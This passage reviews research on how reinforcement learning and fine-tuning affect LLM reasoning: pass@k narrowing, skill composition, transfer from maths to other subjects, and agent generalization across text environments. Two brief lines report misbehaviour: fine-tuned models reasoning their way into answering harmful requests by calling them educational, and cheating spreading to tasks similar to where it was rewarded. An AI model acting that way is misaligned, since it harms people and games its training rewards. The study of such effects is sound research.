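Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. After that, the model mainly improved on its training problems, where pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, and pass@256 declined on both test sets. So the narrowing depends on how long training continues. On MATH500, the models trained with each of the six reinforcement algorithms tested had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model.

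A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a competition at least once. The reinforced version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the reinforced one 20, including one the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make models more reliable at what they can already do, without adding new ways of reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model did raise pass@k for every k they tested.

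A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had written at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 school-level problems they read. They found the same pattern in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing.

A high pass@256 is also of limited use unless someone can pick out the correct answer from the 256 attempts. That is easy when a program can check each one, but otherwise the user mostly benefits from a higher pass@1.

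*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum presents problems in a chosen order. Training on easier problems first might raise the model's success rate on a hard problem enough to earn a first reward. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training or better exploration would take models beyond what their base versions can do.

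### Combining separately learned skills

Greater reliability can amount to a new ability if a problem requires several steps in a row. Suppose each new problem chains together three problems from the invented example, and the model must solve all three. If successes are independent, the base model solves a chain once in 8,000 attempts, so its pass@64 is 0.8%. The trained model can solve all three problems in 34% of the chains (0.7³), and 64 attempts are almost certain to be enough for those. Its pass@64 is therefore 34%, even though the base model had the higher pass@64 on single problems.

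*Composition-RL* (2026) trained some models by reinforcement on single problems and others on chains of two, in which the model needs the answer to the first problem to solve the second. It then tested both groups on chains of three.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 8 | 46% | 74% |
| 14 | 70% | 80% |
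| 30 | 58% | 78% |

Training on chains of two problems clearly helped models solve longer chains. Part of the gain may come from learning to carry a result from one problem to the next, which is a general skill rather than new mathematics.

The structure of the combination also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the number puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. It represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used new tree shapes. They mastered balanced shapes such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deep, lopsided ones, and remained weak on lopsided shapes with most of the calculation on the right, such as 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)), possibly because a model writes from left to right and has to commit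 to "50 −" before it writes the rest. Pass@k only counts solved problems, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

Results are worse when the model must merge two skills into one solution instead of using them one after the other. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement on single mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Accuracy did not improve on problems that required both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials, and it mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

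These results resemble those on stitching. When problems are chained, solving one leaves the model at the start of another ordinary problem, a kind of state that occurred in training. When problems are merged, the model is partway through a solution unlike any it has written, which is an unfamiliar state, like that of the box-moving agent when its boxes were scattered between two familiar arrangements.

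### From mathematics to other subjects

Hou and colleagues trained their reinforced model only on maths, and its average maths score rose from 42.7 to 50.9. Its average on twelve tests of other reasoning rose more, from 33.8 to 43.8, but the gains were uneven.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement on maths |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 9.2 | 45.7 |
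| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 40.1 | 43.6 |
| GroundCocoa (conditional reasoning) | 34.7 | 34.8 |

Some of this gain may not come from better reasoning. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers to most questions, so guessing would score about 10%. The base model scored slightly less, and a version trained to imitate Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%. Scores that low suggest that the models often failed to give an answer in a form the scoring program could parse. Reinforcement may have taught the model to finish with a clear answer, which would raise its score in every subject.

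The most detailed figures on transfer from maths to programming come from training by imitation. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 maths problems with long written reasoning. The table shows how the model then did on programming and graduate-level science.

| Training data | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 44.1% |
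| Maths with long reasoning | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Number puzzles with long reasoning | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Lower-quality maths solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% |

Even simple number puzzles helped with science and programming, so the model probably learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The same amount of training on programming itself helped more with programming, raising the score to 66.9%.

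Transfer also needed enough training. After one pass through the data, the model had improved substantially in maths but little in other subjects, and had got worse in some of them. Its performance in those subjects recovered and then improved over eight passes. Smaller models often copied the length of the reasoning without becoming much better at reasoning.

The training also made models less safe. They more often reasoned their way into answering harmful requests, for instance by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes. So a habit can transfer to situations where it is unwanted. Ren and colleagues used only imitation, so their results show that transfer from maths to programming doesn't require reinforcement, but they don't show how much reinforcement would add.

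### Training agents in one environment and testing them in others

An *agent* built on a language model acts over many steps, for example by clicking through web pages or typing commands. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained such agents by reinforcement in one text-based environment and tested them in others.

Liu and colleagues used four environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a suitable product in an online shop, and in Sokoban it pushes a box to a target. In ALFWorld it does household tasks with commands such as "open fridge", and in SciWorld it carries out laboratory experiments with a larger set of similar commands. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after extensive reinforcement, so they first fine-tuned it on demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained a separate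 copy by reinforcement in each environment. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, and its last column gives the average change in the three environments where the agent did not train.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 |
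| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% | −2.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment where it trained and got worse in all the others. In a second set of runs without the demonstrations, four of the six results in other environments also fell, and the remaining two rose by at most 1.5 points.

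The gains from maths to other subjects don't necessarily contradict this result, because those tests all ask for some reasoning followed by an answer, while each agent environment has its own commands and rewards different habits. Liu and colleagues also started from a model that already followed instructions, so their agents had less to gain from learning to respond in a readable form.

Similarity between environments did not predict transfer. ALFWorld is the most similar to SciWorld, yet training in ALFWorld reduced success in SciWorld more than training in WebShop or Sokoban did. Cheating, by contrast, spread more readily to tasks similar to those where it had earned reward. Success in other environments fell less after training in environments with long state descriptions and long tasks. States in ALFWorld averaged 1,572 characters, compared with about 2,900 to 3,100 in the others, and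 WebShop had the shortest episodes. With only four environments, though, many other properties could explain the same ranking.

How much the agent learned also matters. Training on SciWorld caused the smallest losses, but that agent had improved least on its own task. When Liu and colleagues trained it for longer, its improvement doubled to 41.8 points and its average loss elsewhere grew from 2.2 to 4.0. The Sokoban agent's loss grew from 3.7 to 4.7 as its improvement rose to 68.4 points. The ALFWorld agent improved less than this and still lost more, so the choice of environment seems to make some difference.

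Liu and colleagues tested the effect of longer state descriptions directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to half the training episodes. Across both sets of runs, this raised success in 11 of 15 combinations of training and test environment. The WebShop agent's success in ALFWorld rose from 17.0% to 25.8%, which was above its starting level. In the other 14 combinations the agent still did worse than before reinforcement, so the added text mostly made the drop in success smaller rather than producing a gain. They suggest, for example, inserting pages from WebShop into ALFWorld, but this would make WebShop a less independent test.

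Letting the agent write out its reasoning before each action often prevented larger drops in performance outside the training environment. The agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. In ALFWorld, agents without written reasoning still did well, and in one set of runs they did slightly better than those with it, so their success in training didn't show how badly they would do elsewhere. In Sokoban, however, three of the agents trained in other environments did better without written reasoning.

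The initial fine-tuning protected performance in the environments it included. After reinforcement in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without the fine-tuning, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and it had the opposite effect there. After reinforcement in WebShop, success in Sokoban rose from 12.5% to 12.8% without the fine-tuning, but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.
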